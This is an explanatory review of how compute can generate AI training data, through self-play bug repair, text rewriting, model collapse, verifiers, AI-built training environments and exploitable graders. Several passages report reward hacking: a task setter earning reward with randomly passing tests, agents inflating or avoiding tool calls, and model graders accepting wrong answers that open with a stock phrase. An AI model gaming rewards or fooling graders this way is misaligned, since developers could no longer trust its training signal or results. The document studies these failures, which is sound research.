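As in *Absolute Zero*, the task starts from a known answer, here the working program. Automatic checks reject badly made bugs. One check restores each altered file on its own and rejects the bug if there is a file whose restoration doesn't make at least one failing test pass, because that file would be irrelevant to the bug.

The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Throughout training, it outscored a model that learned from the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Its scores kept improving over the experiment's 150 steps, but the run was too short to tell whether they would later level off.

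A model that kept creating new bugs did better than one that only practised repairs on bugs saved from an earlier self-play run. Rewarding the bug-writer for getting the difficulty right made almost no difference. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. A simple request for bugs led to trivial one-line changes, while the best results came from deleting large pieces of code and undoing past improvements recorded in each project's history.

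Much of the variety in these tasks therefore came from human programmers' earlier work. Wei and colleagues compare *Absolute Zero* to a person who can interact only with Python, and who could learn every detail of the language but would miss most of what programmers have put into real software. Creating each bug requires no new human work, so a fixed set of repositories can supply many tasks, although it may eventually run out of useful ones.

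### Why a task setter can stop teaching

Wei and colleagues doubt that this kind of self-play can continue indefinitely as it does in chess. A chess player can win only by beating the opponent, which exposes the opponent's weaknesses, whereas a task setter can earn its reward without teaching the solver anything.

With eight attempts per task, the bug-writer in their system gets the highest reward when about 20% of attempts succeed. It could reach that rate by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time. The solver could then do nothing to improve its results, and the bug-writer would keep getting a high reward without changing the task. Banning random tests does not fully solve the problem, because a test could instead pass or fail based on a number computed from the solver's code that is unpredictable but always the same for the same code.

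PAIRED's reward would be harder to exploit in this way. If two solvers face a test that passes at random, their average scores are the same and the designer gets no reward. But a designer could still focus on one narrow skill. Wei and colleagues give the example of multiplying ever longer numbers. The designer can always add digits until the solver fails often enough, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves but cover only a tiny range of skills.

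One recommendation is to base tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and to keep the task setter close to its original instructions. This makes the process more stable but gives up some of the independence from human material that made AlphaZero striking.

### From chess to driving

AlphaZero had cheap, exact checking, a fast simulator and an opponent that always matched its ability. Other fields have these advantages to different degrees.

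Competitive programming is close to ideal for self-play. A computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second, and no separate simulator is needed because running the program is the real task. The difficulty is checking solutions to newly invented problems. A slow but simple program can often compute the right answers for small inputs, but tests based on those answers may miss errors that appear only with larger or unusual inputs. Training can then reward incorrect programs. A language model can also keep producing harder problems, but they must require new ideas, not just longer calculations.

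Designing AI experiments is harder to practise this way. The nearest thing to a simulator is a training run on a small model. If each run took one hour on one chip, eight attempts at each of a thousand tasks would use 8,000 chip-hours. Results also vary by chance, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. A grader can measure whether a change made training faster, but judging whether the experiment tested something useful is much harder.

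In his article for Forethought, Davidson is more optimistic because AI companies can observe their own research, see where their models fail and build exercises around those failures. That would reduce the need for outside data. But if the checks require training runs, the compute they need would still limit how fast the models could practise.

Driving is even less like chess. Training on real roads cannot run faster than real time, and mistakes can kill people. A simulator can run faster, but it has to predict how other drivers and pedestrians will behave. Wei and colleagues note that self-play without human data may fail to produce good behaviour around people. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second player earns most by accepting any positive offer, but real people often reject offers they consider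 unfair. Simulated cars that learned only from one another could likewise develop habits that human drivers don't expect.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to warn against extrapolating from AlphaZero. According to Transformer's summary of their case study, self-driving cars developed through a similar process of self-play, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. Sceptics expect the same delays when AI systems learn other real-world tasks.

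Davidson replies that a better learning algorithm would need far fewer real trials. Transformer gives the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. Such an algorithm might come from work on digital tasks and then carry over to physical ones, much as AlphaZero's algorithm worked for several games.

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, but only after many years of learning to see, move and understand other people. An AI system would need to get a similar foundation from video, simulation or other tasks. If it could, the argument from self-driving cars would be a much weaker prediction of how long learning takes.

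Showing that the system is safe could still take a long time. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles. A company would need about three million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its new system is at least as safe. A better learning algorithm would not reduce that number. A larger fleet could cover the distance sooner, and a simulator could replace some of the driving if road tests had already shown its predictions were accurate.

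## What computation can add to a dataset

Self-play uses compute to generate practice for a model. Developers also use compute to make text and worked examples for pretraining and fine-tuning. They can rewrite existing text, collect a stronger model's outputs, keep the correct answers from many attempts, or have a model think for longer and train on the result.

### Four ways to make training data

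A developer can rewrite a document by giving it to a model with an instruction such as "turn this into an encyclopaedia article". *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes rewriting each web page several times in this way. Each version differs because the model samples its words at random. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Other developers ask for tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers.

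*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much compute it takes to rewrite text as training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Rewriting takes about four, two to read the source and two to write the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, making a token takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it, and a small rewriter needs far less.

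Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Transformer reports that AI companies routinely use their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. It also reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' output. Distillation can multiply a smaller company's effective compute severalfold, but the company with the strongest model has no stronger one to distill from.

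Sampling and verifying produces training data without a stronger model. As in reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times and a checker grades the attempts. The developer keeps the correct solutions as training examples, which can also be used to train other models.

The last method is iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a model spends an hour on a question it would normally answer in a minute, which lets it try several approaches and correct its mistakes. In the distillation step, the developer trains the model to produce the better answer quickly. The improved model then repeats the process on a harder question. AlphaZero works this way, using search for amplification. In his Forethought article, Davidson expects AI to use this method to write demonstrations better than any in its training data.

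A model can be trained without a checker on answers it reached by thinking longer. This only helps if longer thinking makes the answers more accurate on average, and training will preserve any mistakes that remain. Progress also stalls if an hour of thinking rarely changes the answer the model would have given after a minute.

### Can a model create information it lacks?

A common objection is that a model can't teach itself something it doesn't know. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data people collected about it, and *Y* anything made from *X* alone. Then

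I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of *X*, random or otherwise, can increase what it reveals about *W*.

For example, suppose *X* is a thousand patient records from a drug trial. A model could write a million more records in the same style, but they would not improve the estimate of the drug's effect. An analyst who treated them as real data could become overconfident.

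The inequality applies only if *Y* comes from *X* alone. A teacher model that has read other text adds outside information, as does a search engine or a new measurement. The objection therefore doesn't rule out most distillation, though it does seem to rule out learning anything from rewrites or long chains of thought by a model that has seen only *X*.

The reply is that mutual information measures what data tells a reader with unlimited computation, who has already worked out everything the data implies. If White can force checkmate in eight moves from a chess position, that fact follows from the rules and the placement of the pieces, so such a reader learns nothing from being told it. A real player might have to examine millions of variations to find the mate, but after studying thousands of solved positions may recognise such attacks at a glance. Mathematicians learn from proofs for the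 same reason, even though every theorem already follows from the axioms.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this reply into a measurement. They consider every program that can predict a dataset *X* within a time limit, and choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average number of bits needed to record *X* using *P*'s predictions

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with that much computation can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner. A series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability.

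Finzi and colleagues get a rough estimate of epiplexity by training a neural network and tracking its loss, a measure of prediction error. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the model keeps learning new structure for a long time.

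One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They learned to predict rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 they kept improving with more compute. The three rules are almost identical as programs and take the same amount of compute to run, so the compute spent on generating data does not determine how much there is to learn from it.

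Even reordering data can help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. A model given the moves first could work out the final position by replaying them, while a model given the final position first had to infer how the game had reached it. The second order was harder to predict, but models learned more structure from it. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

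### Structure that does not transfer

Epiplexity measures how much a model can learn from data, but Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what the model learns will help with any particular task. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn language better if they first train on patterns such as cellular automata or nested brackets, which a computer can generate in unlimited amounts without any human text.

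When total compute was fixed, training partly on such patterns never produced a better model of natural text than training on text alone. This held for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, and also when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated many times. The experiments reproduced an earlier result in which cellular automata improved perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. But better starting weights improved the comparison model more and closed the gap.

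The artificial patterns helped when added to the text budget, but only when text was very scarce. They helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, and the benefit was gone by one billion. Models also forgot the patterns once they started training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' performance on language.

Computation can add something useful to a dataset despite the data-processing inequality, but only if the results are relevant to the skill the model needs. For example, solved chess positions help a model learn chess, but cellular automata seem to have little to do with English.

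### Model collapse

Even relevant text can make a model worse if it is unchecked output from an earlier model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. They called the resulting decline "model collapse".

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one passage in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes a million passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The disease is then missing from the training data of the next model and every later one, unless someone adds outside text. In a simplified mathematical version of this process, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variety of the output eventually shrinks to zero.

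The main experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. This reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next model. Over successive generations trained with no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

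The experiment became a well-known warning about AI-written text on the web. But it discarded most or all of the real data and did not filter the artificial data for quality, whereas a developer can keep its old corpus and reject bad output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors grew from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to the originals and all earlier output, errors stayed level or fell.

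The second series had more data, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried entirely artificial datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A linear model shows why. If new data replaces old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the total is 100 times the first generation's error. If data accumulates, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much as the first:

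1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds about 1.65, no matter how many generations are added. If the dataset grows but is entirely artificial, the additions shrink only as 1/*i*, so their sum reaches about 5.2 after 100 generations and grows without limit.

In a test on pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Keeping the real data mostly prevents damage, but it gives a model little new information.

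### What a verifier adds

A model can improve by training on its own output if a verifier filters that output first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. The generator then produced new digits, a verifier accepted or rejected each one, and the generator trained on the accepted ones. After 40 rounds, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits deteriorated badly.

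This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the verifier contains information the generator lacks. Each verdict is only a yes or no, but the information accumulates over thousands of verdicts. Yi and colleagues also show, again for a linear model, that repeated retraining moves the generator towards the verifier's own estimate. If the verifier is biased, early gains level off and may reverse. The verifier's strictness affects how quickly the generator converges but not the point it converges to.

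A program that checks proofs improves training data through computation alone, since it contains no information about the world beyond the rules of logic. It can be reliable enough to use for many rounds of training, whereas a human judge or another model may have biases that the trained model gradually learns.

How data is selected can matter more than whether a human or a model wrote it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on the unfiltered set, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset.

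### How much synthetic text to use

Recent pretraining experiments test much larger models than the collapse studies did. They ask what share of the training text should be synthetic.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Rewritten web pages alone worked no better than the originals. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Textbooks that a model wrote from only web keywords or outlines were notably worse when used alone.

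The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters worked better than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as the baseline, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages. They also measured only how well the trained models predict text, not how well those models perform tasks.

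Roberts and colleagues used a better-filtered collection of educational web pages and included the computation used for rewriting in the compute budget. They fitted a formula to results from small models and used it to predict the best mixture for larger ones. The predicted best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. They trained a model with 22 billion weights on the 32% mixture. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction and lower than in matching runs with 0%, 50% or 100% rewrites.

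The best share rises with scale partly because a small rewriter needs less compute relative to a larger training run. The rewriter had 1.7 billion weights, so by the compute formula above, rewriting took less than 2% of the compute for the 22-billion-weight run.

The large model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 test sources, though it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. So a rewriter's ability does not set a hard limit on what a model can learn with its help. But much of the gain looks like distillation. About a third of the average improvement over natural text came from one source, a collection of computer code. The educational web pages contained little code, but the rewriter had trained on a lot of it. For the mathematics and code tests, the best mixture was eventually 100% rewrites, probably for the same reason.

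A second experiment removed nearly all of that outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues used a fixed set of 5 billion tokens to train a rewriter no larger than the final model. The rewriter's only other training data was 1,000 example rewrites by a stronger model, to teach it to follow the instructions. They then trained final models with up to 3 billion weights on the original text, the rewrites or both.

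Models trained only on the original text began to get worse after about three passes over it. At every model size, the best mixture of original text and rewrites beat the best result from the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. At 71%, generating the rewrites took almost a third of all the compute.

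This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn more from a corpus when another model rewrites it, even if the rewriting model has learned almost nothing from other data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports that a model with 1.1 billion weights did better on unseen text when synthetic text made from a limited natural corpus was added to its training data. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues repeated their work with a different collection of web text, which they think suggests that high-quality natural text has less to gain from it.

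Other experiments found quite different best shares:

| Source | Scale | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 1 billion weights and 50 billion tokens in the detailed search | About 30% |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) | 21 billion tokens | 60–80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) | 3 billion weights, about 1 trillion tokens | About 12.5% |
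| Same source | 6 billion weights, about 1 trillion tokens | About 25%, the highest share tested |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | 22 billion weights | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion tokens of text | 3 billion weights | 71%, with the most compute |

The experiment in which 60–80% worked best scored models on benchmark tasks rather than on predicting ordinary text, which may explain part of the difference. The best share also depends on how scarce real text is and whether the generator has knowledge that the corpus lacks. *Continually self-improving AI* notes that purely synthetic data is often most efficient in distillation, but mixtures worked better in its own experiments.

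Mixing synthetic text with real text can also make a model worse. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), language models trained with a fixed share of synthetic text throughout performed worse than those trained only on real text, and larger shares did more harm. Training on synthetic text first and real text afterwards reduced the harm. When the amount of real text was fixed, training first on high-quality synthetic text helped, and text from a weaker generator gave smaller gains.

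### What compute can buy

A developer can use compute to derive the consequences of knowledge it already has, such as proofs, working programs and strong chess moves. It can also use compute to generate many restatements of that knowledge, which help because today's models learn poorly from a single reading.

Much of AI research belongs in this group, because a company can find out whether a training method works by running it. This turns part of the data shortage facing a software intelligence explosion into a compute shortage. Transformer cites guesses that generating data already takes around 20% of AI companies' compute.

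Compute can't supply facts that the existing data doesn't settle, such as whether a drug slows ageing or how an experienced engineer at a chip factory deals with an unusual fault. In principle, a sufficiently exact simulation of the world would reveal these facts. But sceptics describe what Transformer calls a catch-22: models don't understand messy real settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have such data.

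Skills such as clear writing or good research judgment fall between these cases. A model can produce endless attempts, but no program can reliably tell which are best. People, or models that have learned from people, have to supply the standard. This may not require much outside material. Roberts and colleagues used only 1,000 examples to teach their rewriters to follow instructions, and Yi and colleagues' verifier gave only a yes or no for each digit. But a model that trains on its own output for many rounds will follow that standard closely, including its mistakes.

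## Training environments built by AI

An AI system that builds a training environment has to produce several parts that agree with one another: the data, the tools for acting on it, the instruction, a solution and a grader. A model can learn something from a flawed paragraph, but a practice task is worthless if its website lacks a submit button or its grader expects the wrong number. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model generated 500 websites in a single pass, only 48.6% of the tasks on them could be completed. Researchers now try to build the parts in an order that prevents such faults, or to find and repair the faults before training starts.

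### From a short description to a graded task

Earlier generators usually wrote the task first and worked out the answer afterwards. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a system from Amazon, reverses this order. Its builder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first writes a blueprint containing the solution, the data it requires and the grading criteria. The system then creates the environment.

Noronha and colleagues follow one task through the whole process. It starts from a subject (purchasing and supplier risk), a type of platform, and three tools that list topics, show a dataset's columns and run code. The builder generates a fictional company that makes precision parts and has 200 suppliers, and a user named Marcus Caldwell, who is a purchasing manager. The system also samples difficulty settings, such as how many conditions the agent must combine and how much the request leaves out.

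The builder then plans the solution. The agent has to pick out this quarter's deliveries from metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region, work out what share arrived on time, find the company's target in a table of policies, and compare the two. In the request, the manager says something is off in last week's report on these suppliers and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter", but doesn't mention any of the steps.

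The blueprint also includes traps. Eight delivery records have the right region code but also an override that moves them to another region. Twelve use a retired name for the product category. A second policy sets a target of 85%, but for a different measure. The log shows 50 rows at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page misses almost half of the 96 relevant deliveries.

Before building anything, the system checks that the agent can discover every fact the request leaves out and that the tools support the planned solution. It then creates a database with 800 delivery records and 200 policies. It computes the reference answer by running the planned solution on the finished database, ignoring any numbers the builder proposed. The answer is that 78 of the 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, were on time, against a target of 90%.

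To pass, the agent must report a rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, cite the 90% target and conclude that the suppliers miss it. The grader has to check the target separately, because an agent that picked the 85% policy by mistake would reach the same conclusion. Further checks cover the other traps. The grader uses fixed rules for anything with a definite answer, and language models for open-ended answers and the agent's method.

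The system accepts the task only if the agent can reach all the necessary data and no other answer is equally defensible. If it finds a fault, it repairs and rebuilds the part responsible. It can also use agents' results to adjust the next batch, making a type of task easier if agents succeed less than 30% of the time and harder if they succeed more than 80%.

Working backwards from a solution lets a model set tasks that a stronger model finds hard, since hiding a fact in a database takes less skill than finding it. With the harder settings, 39% of the finished tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 (an average score below 0.30 over eight attempts), compared with 21.5% of 300 tasks that human experts had written for the same tools. But much of the added difficulty comes from vague requests, misleading records and longer chains of lookups. Practice on such tasks may make an agent search more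 carefully without teaching it anything new about purchasing.

### Faults that look like difficulty

A developer can't tell from a model's repeated failures alone whether a task is hard or broken. In the harder *AutoGym* batch, 57% of the 350 candidates seemed hard for Opus. After three rounds of repair, 280 remained and 39% of them were hard, so the number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143 even though the batch had shrunk, which means that dozens of the tasks that had given Opus trouble were easy tasks with faults.

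Some faults can survive these checks. Noronha and colleagues print another finished task, in which an agent ranks schools by how far they fall short of an 85% target for completing evaluations on time. One school's record shows 20 of 24 due evaluations completed on time and gives the rate as 84.6%, but the correct rate is 83.3%. The grader accepts a shortfall within half a point of 0.4, so an agent that recalculated the rate from the counts would answer 1.7 and fail. The discrepancy may be a misprint in the paper. If it is in the task itself, the planned solution would still have run without trouble, because it uses the listed rate and not the counts.

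Human inspectors checked all 577 tasks that survived repair in this experiment, across an easier and a harder batch. Noronha and colleagues do not report how many faults the inspectors found, a number that would show how well the system could work without human inspection.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much different checks improved their generated websites, which had an average of 12.4 faults each, such as dead links, prices that differed between pages and forms that nobody could submit. Fixed rules raised the share of tasks that could be completed only from 48.6% to 53.2%, and human testers completed fewer tasks than before. A single GPT-4 checker raised the share to 70.4%. The full method combines fixed rules with four GPT-4 checkers, one of which traces each task from start to finish. It raised the share to 90.7% after three rounds of repair and to 94.8% in its final form, taking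 an average of 18 minutes per website.

They then used RL to train a tiny agent, with fewer than 10 million weights, to choose clicks and keystrokes. They tested it without further training on three existing sets of web tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed.

| Test | Trained on raw websites | Trained on repaired websites, rewarded only for finishing | Trained on repaired websites, also rewarded for progress |
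|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (a text-only subset) | 12.4 | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| WebShop | 29.6 | 37.2 | 43.8 |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9 | 48.5 | 55.4 |

Without the extra rewards for progress, training on repaired websites added 2.3 to 9.6 points. The smallest gain, on WebArena, is within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues note that the other two tests are more like the generated websites than WebArena is.

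Tasks that could not be completed did the most damage. Without the checker that traces whole tasks, the agent's success rate on unseen generated websites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. The damage may be smaller for large language models that learn by comparing groups of attempts, because an impossible task only wastes compute. A grader that rewards wrong answers could do more harm, and finding one way to complete a task does not show that its grader rejects wrong answers.

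### Rewriting tasks that already work

Another way to limit faults is to start with a working task. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model 100 command-line tasks to rewrite. Each task came with an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a container that packages the software needed to run it.

The model under training first attempts each task several times to establish its pass rate. The system then chooses whether to make the new version harder, easier or different but about as difficult, and whether to keep the same skills or bring in neighbouring ones, based on which change has a predicted pass rate closest to 50%. The predictions assume that making a task harder lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points and making it easier raises it by 25, with smaller shifts for changes that bring in neighbouring skills. Wu and colleagues do not claim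 that the finished tasks match these assumed shifts.

In one original task, the agent had to install a program as a system service, route its logs, and write a script to detect repeated crashes. The model never succeeded. In the rewritten version, the logs are fixed files and the agent only has to analyse them, so it can practise the analysis without first getting the whole installation right.

The builder rewrites all five parts together, and a task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests. Wu and colleagues needed 291 attempts to get 100 accepted tasks. The check shows that the solution and tests agree, but the same model wrote both and could have misread the instruction the same way in both.

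Training on the 100 rewritten tasks raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of command-line tasks and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4% to 77.1%, which suggests that the training also helped it repair software. Simpler recipes produced most of the gain. The best one for each test reached 46.8%, 27.3% and 75.8%, so choosing a different change for each task added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. They also did not train a model on the original 100 tasks, so the experiment does not show how much the rewriting contributed.

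### Tools made from known answers

*AutoGym* hides an answer in a database. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the steps towards an answer into tools. Its builder, the Chinese model GLM-4.6, uses a collection of texts to write a question that takes several steps to answer, along with the smaller questions that lead to that answer and an answer to each.

Suppose the main question is which of two cities will be warmer on Saturday, and the smaller questions are what the forecast is for each city. For each smaller question, the builder describes a suitable tool, writes it as a Python function and runs it. If the output contains the known answer, the builder keeps the function. Otherwise, it tries again. It then merges functions that do the same job, so one weather tool covers both cities.

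People do not have to check each tool. But a function that gives the right forecast for two cities may return nonsense for a third, and an agent that explores during training could learn from that nonsense.

The agent also sees irrelevant tools, some of them similar to the ones it needs. Its reward depends on the share of smaller questions it solves, *r*, and on the number solved per tool call, *p*:

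reward = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

If the agent solves three of four questions with six tool calls, *r* is 0.75, *p* is 0.5 and the reward is 0.6. When Tian and colleagues rewarded only *r*, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. Training also collapsed when they rewarded only *p*, as the agent began to avoid using tools.

A Qwen model with 32 billion weights was trained first on AI-generated demonstrations and then through practice in the environments. The table compares its scores with the builder's on three existing tests of tool use.

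| Test | Original model | After demonstrations | After practice | GLM-4.6, the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn | 47.9 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 49.7 | 52.3 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| ACEBench | 59.8 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 80.0 |

Training in the generated environments therefore improved performance on tools and tasks that the builder had not written, but scores on competition mathematics hardly changed.

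*ReSyn*, another pipeline, uses graders written as code. Training with them beat training on model-written solutions by a relative 14%, such as from 50 to 57. This is useful for automated environment-building because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a builder that can write a sound checker doesn't need to solve every problem it sets.

### Learning from a stronger builder

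The model that Tian and colleagues trained never surpassed the model that wrote its training tasks on any of the three overall scores. Its improvement could therefore be a form of distillation through those tasks. The company with the strongest model can't improve it this way, because it has no stronger model to distill from.

The tiny web agent scored higher on all three outside tests than GPT-4, which had checked its training websites. But both models could see only a text version of each page and choose from a fixed list of actions, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the higher scores do not make their agent better at ordinary browsing. *AutoGym* provides less evidence about training. An 8-billion-parameter model earned steadily more reward over 500 training steps on 600 generated tasks, but Noronha and colleagues did not test it on tasks from other sources.

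Wei and colleagues' software self-play is better evidence that a model can improve without a stronger model to build its environments, because the same model planted the bugs and learned to repair them. DeepSeek's account of V4.1-Flash suggests that AI-built environments also help much larger models, though people still helped make the tasks.

### What people and existing material still supplied

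The four pipelines needed quite different things to start with.

| Pipeline | Supplied by people or taken from existing material | AI model used to build or check |
|---|---|---|
| Noronha and colleagues | Subject and tool definitions, internal documents, web pages, a catalogue of reasoning patterns, inspection of 577 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Website descriptions, categories of fault, rules for repairs and for changes to the database | GPT-4 for checking |
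| Wu and colleagues | 100 complete working tasks, six kinds of rewriting and their assumed effects on difficulty | Not named |
| Tian and colleagues | Source texts and, for the demonstrations, descriptions of 19,036 tools from 1,585 services | GLM-4.6 |

*AutoForge* builds environments from tool documentation, according to Tian and colleagues. Wu and colleagues describe *CLI-Gym*, which breaks a working computer system so that an agent can practise repairing it, and *TerminalTraj*, which builds tasks from code repositories.

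Most of this material already exists, and developers can reuse it. Relying on it limits the variety of tasks more than their number, because a pipeline that starts from public software tools will produce few tasks about work that leaves no public record.

People also choose which skills to train, although AI can now do part of this. When Noronha and colleagues analysed the failed attempts of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, they found that it often made mistakes with dates, time zones and schedules. *AutoGym* then generated 92 tasks focused on this weakness. About 41% of them were medium or hard for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11% for Opus. Because this method relies on recorded failures, it doesn't find skills that nobody has yet tried to test.

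### Scaling up without losing quality

The practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI said the main difficulty was making more environments without letting their quality drop. The experiments above are too small to test this. Wu and colleagues trained on 100 tasks, and *AutoGym*'s 577 tasks are still few enough for people to inspect them all. If each inspection took 20 minutes, inspecting those 577 tasks would take about 190 hours, but inspecting 100,000 would take about 33,000 hours, or around 18 years of full-time work for one person.

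A large company could pay for that if ordinary reviewers were good enough. Peter McIntyre says they aren't good enough for his company's tasks on resisting malicious instructions. Like some of the interviewees, he sells environments and benefits if developers believe good ones are hard to make. But the faults in the generated websites and in *AutoGym*'s first drafts support their view that quality is a real problem.

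Some of that problem probably comes from the limits of the AI models used to build environments up to early 2026. Zhang and colleagues used checkers based on GPT-4, first released in 2023, to almost double the share of workable tasks. *AutoGym* used a mid-priced model rather than the strongest one available. Better models should make fewer mistakes and catch more of them, and a developer can discard any remaining faulty tasks it can identify. Discarding half of all candidates roughly doubles the compute needed per usable task but takes no extra human work.

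Other faults are harder to remove because running the environment does not reveal them. A language model that rated *AutoGym*'s harder batch gave its lowest mark, 78 out of 100, for the tools' resemblance to those of the real platform. It also marked the environments down because some traps looked unnatural. The builder has to learn from purchasing managers, or from records of their work, whether they would recognise the problem as part of their job. As models improve, they also need harder tasks, and fewer people are qualified to judge whether those tasks are sound.

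DeepSeek combined automated task building with human help, which fits both explanations. A developer could measure how much of the problem better builder models will solve by running the same pipeline with several generations of model and having experts look for faults without knowing which model made each task. None of the four studies did this.

Experts could inspect a random sample of tasks instead of every one. If they check 300 and find no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch are faulty, whether it contains ten thousand tasks or ten million. Reaching that confidence for each of 50 skills separately would take 15,000 inspections, which the developer would have to repeat whenever a stronger model needed new tasks. The demand for experts would therefore depend on how many skills a developer wants to train and how often it replaces the tasks, not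 on how many tasks it makes. A shortage of experts would slow progress most in fields with few qualified people, such as McIntyre's, and less in fields where an ordinary programmer can spot the faults.

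## Graders that can be exploited

Even if the rest of an environment works, a model can learn the wrong behavior from it when the grader makes mistakes. The grader may accept wrong work (a false pass), such as a program with a bug that none of the tests triggers. It may also reject correct work (a false rejection), such as the answer 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3.

Graders that apply fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular programs for checking mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. They rejected more correct answers when the problems were harder or the answers came from stronger models. Language models used as graders are better at handling answers in unusual forms but are easier to fool. *Reinforcement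 Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) cites tests in which such graders accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

### What each error does to training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could grade these sums perfectly, so the researchers deliberately added errors to the grader and observed the effects.

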